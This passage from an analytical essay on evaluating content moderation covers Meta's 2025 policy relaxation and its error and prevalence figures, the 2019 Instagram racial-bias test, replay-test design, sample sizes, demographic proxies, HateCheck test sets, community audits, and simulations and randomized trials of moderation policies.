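Guriev and colleagues also estimated that the measures worked mostly by making people more concerned about their reputation as a reliable source, or by making sharing more of a nuisance. Changes in belief about the tweets played a negligible part, even for the fact-check. A label may therefore reduce the spread of a falsehood without convincing people who have already seen it that it is false. If most of the harm comes from belief, the 40% in the earlier example would be too optimistic. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that fact-checks and warning labels often reduce belief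 only modestly, and that people tend to keep drawing on false information after a correction. In that study, conversations with an AI system reduced false beliefs but didn't make people better at spotting falsehoods later.

Recent field experiments give little reason to expect that such interventions will change how users behave. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested nudges aimed at people who followed sources of misinformation and found no change in whom they followed. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, in which a filter affected how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. Reducing the visibility of such content still protects readers, but a platform shouldn't count on it to improve behavior as well.

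Another option is prebunking, which teaches people to recognize manipulative techniques before they encounter them. In a large experiment on YouTube, the most effective short video had an effect about as large as the difference between 50% and 56.5%. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) put that effect into a model of how Twitter users share posts. In the model, retweets of untrustworthy sources fell and each user's remaining retweets were concentrated on fewer prominent accounts, but the divisions between groups of users hardly changed. A company that earns money from engagement may be reluctant to adopt a measure with these side effects.

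Platforms can also reduce the penalty for a removal. Meta lets users erase a first strike for a less serious violation by completing a short lesson on the rules. Over three months in early 2025, at least 80% of those who started the lesson finished it and had their restrictions lifted, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Among users who answered a question about the rule, nearly half had not known it. The lesson lowers S because users whose posts are wrongly removed no longer have to lose access to features, although they still have to sit through a lesson when they broke no rule.

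### What Meta relaxed in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta chose to catch less harmful content so that it would wrongly remove fewer posts, a trade-off Zuckerberg (2025) described in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*.

Meta changed its written rules and its enforcement together. It dropped a number of restrictions on speech about immigration, gender identity and gender. Joel Kaplan, by then the company's head of global affairs, said people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say on television or in Congress, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg announces major changes to Meta's content moderation policies*. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Oversight Board Is Worried Meta’s New Policies Will Harm Human Rights* reports that the newly permitted statements listed in training materials included calling transgender people mentally ill. In the same announcement, Meta said it would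 end professional fact-checking in the United States.

For less serious violations, Meta began to rely more on user reports and less on software that searches for violations. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them, and raised the thresholds of others. It also required several layers of review for some removals. Under the cost rule, a higher threshold puts more weight on S relative to H. Dropping a restriction goes further, because the speech it covered no longer counts as a violation, however certain the classifier is.

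The two kinds of change can affect the same community in opposite ways. A transgender user may have fewer posts wrongly removed by a classifier but see more insults that the rules now permit. EFF was encouraged that Meta acknowledged mistakes in automated flagging, some of which had reportedly led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It later criticized Meta for relaxing its rules selectively, particularly by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. FIRE, a US free-speech organization, said the changes aligned well with its own proposals. In April 2025 the Oversight Board called on Meta to address possible harm to LGBTQ+ people and immigrants. But the Board agreed with Meta that two provocative posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms and sports should stay up, because they concerned matters of public debate.

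### Meta's mistakes after the change

Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. That implies a precision of 80% to 90%. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. By the second quarter, it had cut weekly mistakes there by more than 75%.

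Meta's first worldwide figures, for the third quarter of 2025, put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which has since caught up with Facebook. But Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that third quarter, or more than 570,000 a day in total.

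A platform can make fewer mistaken removals simply by removing less content, as Social Media Today points out. If Meta removed a quarter as much content with the same precision, its mistakes would fall by 75%, and so would its correct removals. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. Even if two in ten of the earlier removals were mistakes and Meta had eliminated every one, the total would have fallen only to 5.9 million. At least 2.5 million of the removals Meta no longer made would then have been correct under the old rules.

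That estimate is uncertain because it applies Meta's overall error rate to hateful conduct, where mistakes may be more common, and because people may have posted less hateful content. But it suggests that most of the drop came from permitting or missing more hateful content, rather than from avoiding mistakes.

### Harmful content after the change

Meta reports that the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most categories. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The largest documented rise was in violent and graphic content on Facebook.

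| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First, 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labeled samples |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

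Prevalence roughly tripled over the period, but the new labeling procedures make it unclear how much of the rise was real. The best evidence of a trade-off comes from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed a further increase to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes.

Better software can reduce the amount of violating content that gets missed without lowering precision. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The company's precision stayed at around 90%.

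Prevalence can't show the effect of a looser rule, because it counts only content that breaks the current rule. If Meta permits an insult that it used to ban, people may see it far more often while the prevalence of hateful conduct falls. None of these figures covers misinformation, so they can't show the effect of ending professional fact-checking.

Outside researchers can apply a fixed definition. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased its content moderation. Abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000, according to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that violent threats rose from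 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000. Politicians of both parties received more threats, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

These increases are large, but Meta's changes are not the only possible cause. The second period began as a new president took office, when lawmakers probably received more comments and angrier ones. Meta may also have had more time to delete the older comments before the researchers collected them. A comparison with the same politicians' pages on a platform that had not changed its rules would help separate these explanations.

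Meta does not break down its figures on mistakes, precision or prevalence by community. It samples content in several languages to estimate precision, but publishes a single global estimate for each platform. The only count here for a particular community comes from the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism. Its researchers examined nearly 338,000 comments posted between the start of 2025 and April 7 on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. The Jerusalem Post reports that they found a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic harassment after the changes. Meta rejects the claim that its new policies increased antisemitic content.

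The data begin only six days before Meta's announcement, so there is little to compare the later weeks with. The other study found that hateful comments about members of Congress in general more than quadrupled, so the count doesn't establish that Jewish members fared worse than their colleagues. Finding out would require applying the same method to other members' pages over the same weeks.

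## Testing a proposed policy on past posts

A platform considering a new rule already has millions of past posts to try it on. In a replay test, the platform runs the rule on some of these posts without acting on them and counts how many posts from each community it would have removed. Staff can still change the rule if the result is bad.

### The Instagram test of 2019

The 2019 research at Facebook was a test of this kind. It found that proposed rules would disable Black users' Instagram accounts about 50% more often than white users'. The researchers inferred race from users' activity. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, current and former employees told NBC News that managers had ordered the researchers to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share their findings with colleagues.

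Reports differ on what Facebook launched afterwards. The Hill writes that the company introduced the system despite the findings. Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram’s Racist Algorithm* reports that the rules the researchers had tested never took effect and that Instagram adopted a revised version. Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users* (2020) calls that version only slightly different. Employees said the company barred them from testing the revised version for racial bias. Without another test, the company could not know whether the revision narrowed or widened the gap.

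Facebook didn't deny stopping the research, but it said the method was flawed. Alex Schultz, a vice president, cited concerns about ethics and methodology, and told The Hill that the company had not ignored the research and had set additional standards for analyzing bias. None of these reports explains what the flaw was. The objection is plausible, because the researchers had to guess users' race and such guesses can badly distort a comparison. But a flawed method is a reason to repeat a test with a better one, and according to the employees, the company stopped the research instead.

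The reported result also doesn't show whether the system was making mistakes, since a removal ratio of 1.5 can have several causes. Gizmodo describes an internal chart from July 2019 that suggests one. Facebook's software was removing a higher proportion of hate speech against white people than users reported, and a lower proportion of hate speech against Black, Jewish and transgender people. If Black users lost accounts for angry comments about white people, reviewers would have called those decisions correct, because the rule banned such comments. The researchers would have needed to record which part of the rule was applied in each decision, as well as whether the decision was correct.

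### Running a replay test

The platform first fixes the text of both rules, the model version, any prompt, the thresholds and the penalties. It should also decide in advance which groups to compare and how large a gap would make it change the rule. Otherwise, staff who want to launch the rule can choose the comparison that looks best. Comparing 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about one false alarm on average, even if the rule treated every group alike.

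Next, the platform draws a sample of posts as originally published, including those it later removed. If the sample contained only posts that are still online, the old rule would appear to have removed nothing, and the test would miss any removed posts that the new rule would allow. A simple random sample also contains too few posts from small groups. A community that writes 1% of all posts would supply only about 400 posts in a sample of 40,000. The platform could instead draw 20,000 posts from the community and 20,000 from everyone else, then weight the two groups by their actual shares of all posts when calculating totals for the whole site. The sample should cover an election or a period of protest as well as ordinary weeks.

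The platform then runs both rules and records their decisions. If the penalty depends on repeated violations, it also has to work out what would happen to each account. Suppose a rule disables an account after two violations, each user has published 50 permitted posts, mistakes are independent, and nobody appeals. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 9% of these users would wrongly lose their accounts. With a rate of 2%, about 26% would. Doubling the false positive rate therefore almost triples the number of wrongly disabled accounts.

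Finally, raters judge the posts that the two rules treat differently, because these are the ones the new policy would affect. The raters should know the community's language or dialect and see the conversation around each post, but they should not be told which rule would have removed it. If they disagree about a reclaimed slur, the platform should record how they split as well as the majority view.

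The results in the table are invented. In each group, 1% of the posts break the rule. The old rule removed 338 posts from each group, with a recall of 70%, a false positive rate of 1% and a precision of 41%. The new rule removes the same posts and some others. The ranges in brackets are 95% margins of error.

| | Community | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Removals under the new rule | 570 | 380 |
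| Additional removals | 232 | 42 |
| Mistakes among the additional removals | 212 (91%) | 22 (52%) |
| False positive rate under the new rule | 2.1% (1.9–2.3%) | 1.1% (1.0–1.3%) |
| Precision under the new rule | 28% (24–32%) | 42% (37–47%) |
| Recall under the new rule | 80% | 80% |

The removal ratio is 1.5, with a margin of error from about 1.3 to 1.7. This resembles the Instagram result, but here the cause is clear. The new rule catches 20 more violations in each group, but it also removes 212 more permitted posts from the community and 22 more from everyone else. Raters can establish this by reading only 274 posts. They must also read the 676 posts that both rules removed to calculate the full false positive rates and precision.

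Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed violations are scattered among the posts that neither rule removed. In this example, there are 40 missed violations in 19,430 such posts. If raters read 2,000 of those posts at random, they will find about four violations, and the estimate of recall could lie between roughly 62% and 94%. Raters can narrow this range by reading more of the posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most common, and giving each of those posts less weight in the calculation.

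### How many posts a test needs

A small sample can miss a real gap, and the rarer the mistakes, the larger the sample has to be. Let p₁ and p₂ be two groups' false positive rates. The number of permitted posts that a test needs from each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning the test will show a gap 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test will detect a gap of the stated size 80% of the time. For rates of 1% and 1.5%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0247 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so the platform needs about 7,700 permitted posts from each group. It needs only 2,300 from each to distinguish 1% from 2%, but 163,000 to distinguish 1% from 1.1%.

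These figures assume that the posts are independent. If a few users wrote most of a small community's posts, the sample contains less information than its size suggests, and the platform should draw posts from more authors.

A large platform can easily run a rule on 7,700 posts, and people need to judge only a fraction of them. A finding of "no significant difference" from a few hundred posts is weak evidence that a rule is safe for a community. A very small community may not have published 7,700 posts in the period under study, in which case the platform can report only an estimate with a wide margin of error.

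Much smaller samples can be enough to compare precision, because mistakes are more common among removals than among permitted posts. By the same formula, the Instagram researchers could have distinguished a precision of 90% from one of 80% with about 200 accounts from each group. Reviewers would have read the posts that led the system to mark each account for disabling and judged whether the user had broken the rules. If precision had been much lower for Black users, classifier errors would have been a likely cause of the gap.

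Equal precision across racial groups would not have ruled out unfairness, because flagrant cases can keep a group's precision high even if the system holds its borderline cases to a stricter standard. To check for this, the researchers would also have needed to compare accounts from each group just past the cut-off. A sample of the accounts that the system left alone would have let them estimate the false positive rate and recall. They would also have needed to know how often their guesses about race were right.

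### Guessing which group a user belongs to

Breaking down a replay test by race or religion requires information that platforms rarely record. A common way to estimate race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address along with census data. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain neighborhood. The method then gives someone with that surname in that neighborhood a 75% chance of being Black. It assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

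An analyst can use the 75% as a weight or count the person as Black. Meta counts people as belonging to a group if the estimate exceeds 50%, according to *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024). Either way, some people end up in the wrong group.

Random errors in a proxy make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a proxy misplaces 20% of each of two equally large groups, whose true false positive rates are 1% and 2%. The users it places in the first group are then 80% first-group members and 20% second-group members, so their measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 1.2%. The other group's measured rate is 1.8%, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. If the Instagram researchers' proxy made errors like these, Black users would actually have been twice as likely to lose their accounts.

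The smaller gap also requires a larger sample:

| True false positive rates | Permitted posts per group, with groups known | With a proxy that misplaces 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 6,400 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 21,500 |
| 1% and 1.1% | 163,000 | 453,000 |

The distortion is worse if one group is much smaller than the other. With 900 white users and 100 Black users, the same proxy would label 260 people as Black, but only 80 of them would be Black. If the false positive rate were actually twice as high for Black users, it would then appear only about 27% higher.

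Errors in inferring people's groups can make a gap look larger when they are related to the decision itself. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and rejects everyone in a poor one. The rich neighborhood has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group, and the poor neighborhood has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who infers group from neighborhood will count everyone in the rich area as advantaged and everyone in the poor area as disadvantaged, and will report a gap of 100 points.

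Something similar could have happened at Instagram. If the researchers inferred race partly from dialect, and the classifier wrongly flagged that dialect, the users they counted as Black would have been mainly those most at risk of losing their accounts. Black users who wrote in standard English would have been counted as white and kept their accounts. The measured gap would then exaggerate the difference between Black and white users, although it would still reveal a real problem for people who write in the dialect.

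Using probabilities as weights avoids some of this error. In the bank example, it recovers the true gap of 40 points because the bank treats everyone in a neighborhood alike. But *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the weighted estimate is also biased if decisions depend on race among otherwise similar people, which is the kind of discrimination a test is supposed to detect. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes that proxy information alone generally cannot establish the size of a disparity.

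If some users tell a platform which group they belong to, it can measure how often the proxy is wrong and correct for the errors. For example, if the two groups are the same size and the proxy misclassifies 20% of users at random, dividing the measured gap of 0.6 percentage points by 1 − 2 × 0.2 gives the true gap of one point. Meta has checked the surname method against a paid panel of users who stated their race or ethnicity.

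### The privacy objection

Bogen, who earlier co-wrote Meta's technical paper on measuring racial differences, warns that a wrong guess about someone's traits misrepresents them, while a correct one can reveal that they are gay in a country where that is a crime. Data that a platform creates only to test for bias could also later be used for advertising or reach a government. Bogen considers attempts to guess sexual orientation or gender identity highly problematic, even when well intended.

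Asking users to identify their own demographic group avoids guesswork and respects their choice. Partnership on AI (2025), a nonprofit that develops guidance on responsible AI, includes self-identification and informed, ongoing consent among its principles for demographic data. But people who distrust the company may be less likely to answer, and they may also have the most complaints about moderation, so a survey with a low response rate can give a misleading picture of a community.

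Meta combined the two approaches after the Instagram controversy. Austin (2021), in *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, announced that the company would use the surname method and an optional survey. Instagram (2022) explains that the polling company YouGov collected and encrypted the survey answers, then split them into parts held by several research institutions. Together, the institutions could compute totals for each group without linking an answer to an account, and Instagram received only the totals. Both announcements give content ranking as an example of what the company might study, but neither mentions removals.

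A platform may be able to test for racial disparities without knowing any user's race. Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022), in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, matched US users to counties and examined whether a county's racial make-up was associated with how many people saw its residents' tweets. The same design could compare removal rates, but the results would be about counties and show little about Black users in mostly white ones. Comparing counties also makes any gap between groups look smaller. If the false positive rate is 2% for Black users and 1% for others, it will be 1.6% in a county that is 60% Black and 1.1% in one that is 10% Black.

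Language is often easier to use than place for comparing groups because the post itself reveals it. During India's 2019 general election, Facebook used software to find political posts for human reviewers to check. Relman Colfax's *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* describes how the company tested whether the software was equally accurate across Indian languages and regions. If the software had underestimated the risk in one language, fewer reviewers would have looked at posts in that language. So in the same year that it stopped the Instagram research, Facebook compared groups without guessing any user's identity.

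### Test sets written for the purpose

Some kinds of mistake are too rare to stand out in a replay test. Suppose 0.1% of a community's posts quote abuse in order to condemn it, and the software wrongly removes 84% of them. A sample of 20,000 posts would contain only 20 such posts. The software would wrongly remove about 17 of them, which would be hard to notice among the 200 or so wrong removals expected with a false positive rate of around 1%. Researchers can include as many of these posts as they want in a purpose-written test set.

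Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, one of the best-known test sets for English. They interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate about what moderation systems got wrong, then used the interviews and earlier research to develop 29 tests with 3,728 short examples. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate speech, such as threats or deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants". Many examples come from templates that repeat the same sentence for seven groups, including Muslims, trans people and disabled people. If software treats these versions differently, the difference cannot be due to how the groups behave.

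The table shows how often two systems wrongly flagged harmless examples. The figures for Llama 3 come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) and are averages over several definitions of hate speech.

| Harmless example | Perspective, 2020 | Llama 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate speech to condemn it | 84% | 94% |
| Condemns hate speech without quoting it in full | 82% | 80% |
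| Uses a reclaimed slur | 72% | 71% |
| Negates a hateful statement | 96% | 37% |
| Says something positive about a group | 46% | 15% |
| Mentions a group neutrally | 16% | 8% |

Llama 3 was much better at handling the names of groups, but just as likely to flag people condemning abuse or reclaiming a slur. An overall accuracy figure would hide this pattern. Both systems are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. But a good score from a newer model would be less informative than a bad one, because HateCheck has been public since 2020 and the model may have seen its examples in training.

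Platforms have to check the results on both halves of such a test set. SiftNinja, a commercial product that Röttger and colleagues also tested, flagged none of the neutral statements about groups. That perfect score meant little, because SiftNinja also missed every example that called a group disgusting or vile.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten other languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts consulted each country's laws to decide which groups to include, so the Philippine and Vietnamese sets cover people living with HIV and the Thai set covers vulnerable workers. Language models drafted translations of 655 sentence templates, and native speakers corrected them. Three native speakers then judged each of 16,415 examples, and the researchers discarded any that divided the judges,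 sounded unnatural or depended on context, which left 13,579. The models being evaluated did worst on tests that used local slang.

Discarding disputed examples gives a test set reliable labels but removes the posts that members of a community disagree about. Röttger and colleagues left out humor for this reason. Both multilingual sets omit reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples. A system can therefore pass these tests and still handle contested speech badly. The examples are also short, averaging about nine words in HateCheck, and have no surrounding conversation or known author. No test set measures how many people a mistake will affect, because that depends on how often users write such posts.

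### Audits by affected communities

Replay tests and test sets both rely on someone's definition of a violation, and members of a community may object to that definition. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference, where 16 queer participants examined four hypothetical systems. Four participants considered software that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They used a worksheet with questions about each stage of the system's development, such as who had decided that the problem needed solving.

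The four participants thought the most important decision was how to define "sexually explicit", which comes before training a model. They argued that a definition based on majority norms would get images of drag performers and transgender people removed, whatever the context. In a replay test, raters who applied the same definition would count these removals as correct. The participants also expected creators to censor themselves, which a replay test can't measure because the archive doesn't contain posts that people decided not to publish. They also worried that creators could not contest a removal without knowing what had triggered it.

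These are informed concerns about a type of system, not findings about a particular platform. The participants worked in or around AI and had only 30 minutes for their analysis, and the worksheets may have led the groups to similar answers. Pranav and colleagues present the workshop as a proof of concept. They did not compare it with a technical audit, so they can't say whether it found anything an audit would have missed. A workshop with people who had lost posts or accounts on a real platform would be more informative, and it would need to include members who want stricter moderation as well as those who want less.

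Communities also find problems without being asked. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how a Twitter user noticed a problem with the site's automatic photo cropping in September 2020, and other users then tested whether it favored some faces by race. In another case, a researcher noticed a bias in Booking.com's hotel ratings while using the site and followed up with a formal audit. Discoveries like these usually come after a system is in use.

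A platform can measure the effects a community objects to before it launches a policy. For example, it could ask drag performers and transgender creators to draft their own definition of "sexually explicit", then apply that definition and the platform's to the same past images. The images classified differently would show how much of the community's speech is affected by the wording, and how much explicit material the community's definition would leave up.

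## Simulations and limited trials

A replay test shows which past posts a new rule would have removed, but people change what they post once the rule is in force. Some reword their posts, some stop posting and some leave the platform. Rivals may report one another more often if they learn that reports lead to removals. Each removal also changes what everyone else in the conversation sees and replies to.

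An experiment on Reddit gives an idea of how large such reactions can be. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a test of Post Guidance, a feature that warns users about a community's rules while they are drafting a post. Reddit's automatic filter was 34.9% less likely to remove posts by users who had the feature, but moderators were 17.7% more likely to remove the posts these users went on to submit. The researchers suspect that some users gave up on posts that broke the rules, while others changed a few words to get past the filter.

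After Reddit banned many communities at once, 15.6% of the affected users left the site, according to *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but a small number became much more toxic. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) notes that the same measure can affect users very differently, and that its effects change over time. A rule with equal error rates across communities could therefore still drive out one community faster than another, for instance if members of that community have already lost many posts and expect to lose more.

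### A simulation of who benefits from fact-checking

Neumann and Wolczynski (2023) built a simulator called TACIT for their paper *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* TACIT is an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated people interact according to simple rules. The simulated people follow one another as real users did in a Twitter network. About 75% belong to a majority community, and the rest belong to a minority community or a small community of experts.

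There are two topics, one that matters more to the majority and one that matters more to the minority. Both communities start out equally ill-informed about them. Neumann and Wolczynski give the example of labor law, where citizens might care most about collective bargaining and immigrant workers about work permits, while lawyers understand both.

Each user has a belief score for each topic, from 0 for well informed to 1 for misinformed. Users with high scores post and share more falsehoods. When a user reads an nth post on a topic, the score changes by:

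α × v × (1 + importance) / (n + 1)

Here v is 1 for a falsehood, −1 for accurate information and 0 for a post that is neither. Importance measures how much the topic matters to the user, and α sets the speed of learning. If importance is 0.8, a falsehood adds 0.9α to the score when it is the first post the user reads, but only about 0.16α when it is the tenth. Neumann and Wolczynski adjusted other settings until true and false claims spread in patterns like those measured on Twitter.

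Fact-checking begins midway through each run. Some of the simulated users label a sample of claims as worth checking or not, and software learns from their labels. The software then ranks new claims by multiplying each one's estimated check-worthiness by the number of people it is likely to reach. Fact-checkers can examine only a fixed number of claims at each step, and any claim they find false disappears from the network.

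A community's benefit is how much its members' beliefs improve compared with a run without fact-checking, with more weight given to the topics that matter to them. The disparity ratio is the majority's benefit divided by the minority's, so a ratio of 2 means the majority gains twice as much. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Choice | Method | Everyone's benefit | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit | Disparity ratio |
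|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims used for training | Most widely shared overall | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| | Equal number from each community | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| People who label them | Random users | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| | Equal number from each community | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| | The best-informed community | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
| Claims sent to fact-checkers | Highest-ranked overall | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
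| | Highest-ranked within each topic | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

Sampling training claims equally from each community raised the disparity ratio from 1.33 to 1.86. The minority benefited more than before, but the majority's benefit grew much faster. This is probably because the more varied sample made the software better at recognizing claims worth checking, while the ranking still favored claims with a wide reach. A falsehood that interests three-quarters of the network will usually outrank one that interests a small minority, so most of the extra falsehoods the software caught were probably about the majority's topic.

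When claims are ranked within each topic and each topic gets half of the checks, a falsehood about work permits competes only with other claims on that topic. This change lowered the ratio from 1.94 to 1.32. But the fact-checkers had no extra time, so each additional check on the minority's topic replaced one on a claim that would probably have reached more people. The majority lost more than the minority gained, and the average benefit fell from 0.030 to 0.025.

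Both changes raised the minority's benefit from 0.018 to 0.022 but moved the disparity ratio in opposite directions, so a platform that looked only at the ratio would miss that the minority gained the same amount from each.

Labels from the expert community produced the largest benefit for everyone. This result needs to be verified because the published formula makes well-informed users less likely to label a falsehood as worth checking, which should make experts poor labelers. The formula may be misprinted.

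The fact-checkers in TACIT never make mistakes, so the model can measure unequal benefits but not over-removal. If real fact-checkers knew less about work permits than about collective bargaining, checking more claims about permits could also remove more of the minority's true posts. The model also assumes that software always identifies a claim's topic correctly. Neumann and Wolczynski recommend using the results to rank methods, not to predict the size of their effects. Even the ranking could differ on another network, since they tested only one arrangement of communities and interests.

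### Language models as simulated users

TACIT's simulated users pass on abstract claims and can't reword a post or take offense at a warning, so researchers have begun to simulate users with language models. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) ran each simulated conversation twice, with and without moderation. Each user had a personality and a demographic profile, and the software Perspective classified which posts were toxic.

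The strictest policy banned users after their second toxic post. It cut total toxicity by roughly half, but the platform also lost 45% of its content, including many harmless posts that banned users would otherwise have written. Deleting 45% of posts at random would have reduced toxicity by about 45%, so the bans were only slightly better than chance at targeting toxic content. Personalized warnings lost no content, but they reduced toxicity by at most 11% in any run.

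These figures are reliable only if the simulated users react to moderation as people would, which Fidone and colleagues did not test. They broke down the effects by personality, not by race or sexual orientation, although the simulated users' profiles included both. Those breakdowns would also have been hard to interpret, because Perspective scores African American English and reclaimed slurs inaccurately.

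Two other simulations have been compared with real experiments. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed extra news posts to some of their 13,835 simulated Twitter users. Each percentage point of news added to the feed raised news's share of users' engagement by 1.33 or 1.11 points, depending on how much the researchers added. A field experiment on YouTube had found a similar effect of 1.36 points on the share of news in what people watched.

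Moving news to the top of the feed had a much larger effect in the simulation, but this effect may not carry over to people. Even in the unmodified feed, 70% of the simulated users' reactions went to the first three posts. A person scrolls through a feed, whereas a language model receives the whole feed as one text and may give too much weight to the beginning.

The second comparison was less encouraging. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) recreated a Facebook experiment with 61 million participants. A message naming friends who were voting raised turnout in both versions, but its direct effect was about 3.9 percentage points in the simulation and 0.39 in the real experiment. For every vote gained directly, the real message gained about 4.7 more through friends, compared with 0.4 in the simulation. The differences may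 be partly because the simulated users saw the message for weeks and never met offline. A moderation simulation that underestimated social influence this badly would miss many of the same effects that a replay test misses.

Many simulations have not been checked against human behavior. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) found that seven of the 21 papers it reviewed made no such comparison. Researchers who did check how much behavior varied mostly found less variety among simulated users than among people. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) adds that simulated users often drift toward consensus where real ones would keep arguing.

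Low variety is a particular problem when testing whether a policy affects communities differently. Li and colleagues found no significant differences in the effects by age, gender or education, but they gave their simulated users almost no other characteristics. Real communities also differ in how their posts have been moderated before and how much they trust the platform. Conversely, a model told to play a gay or Muslim user might act out a stereotype and produce a difference that doesn't exist. The models in these studies are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may imitate people better, but that would need testing for each community. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating such simulations as pre-tests, not as substitutes for field experiments.

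### Randomized trials and staged launches

In a randomized trial, a platform randomly assigns users to the new policy or the old one. The two groups are alike on average, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the policy. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two such trials on Nextdoor. In the first, the filter hid an offensive comment only after someone had reported it, and views of such comments fell by just 12%. In the second, Perspective scored each post at publication, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. With only the first trial, the lack of any change in users' behavior could have been due to a weak filter.

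Both trials assigned readers, not authors, to the filter. An author whose post scored above the threshold lost readers in the filtered group but kept those in the other group, regardless of her own group. Comparing the groups therefore shows how the filter affected readers, but not how it affected authors. If Perspective had misread a community's dialect, its members could have lost much of their audience without affecting the results. To measure that harm, a platform has to assign authors randomly, or turn the filter on for some whole communities and not others.

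Spillover, in which effects spread from one group to the other, can also distort a trial. Suppose two equal groups each write 100 abusive comments a day, and the platform applies a new rule to one of them. The rule directly reduces that group's abusive comments by 30. Both groups also write 10 fewer because there is less abuse to answer. The trial result is therefore the difference between 60 comments and 90, a reduction of 30. But if the rule covered everyone, the indirect reduction might double to 20, and abuse would fall by 50 in each group. Members of a minority who are still under the old rule may be among those who benefit most from spillover, in which case the trial would understate how well the rule protects them.

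Shirani and Bayati could measure this error because they could rerun their simulation with everyone or no one receiving the message. They also simulated a staged launch, in which the message went to 20%, then 40%, then 80% of users. Comparing users who had received it with those who had not gave an effect of 3.9 percentage points, whereas the full effect was 5.6 points.

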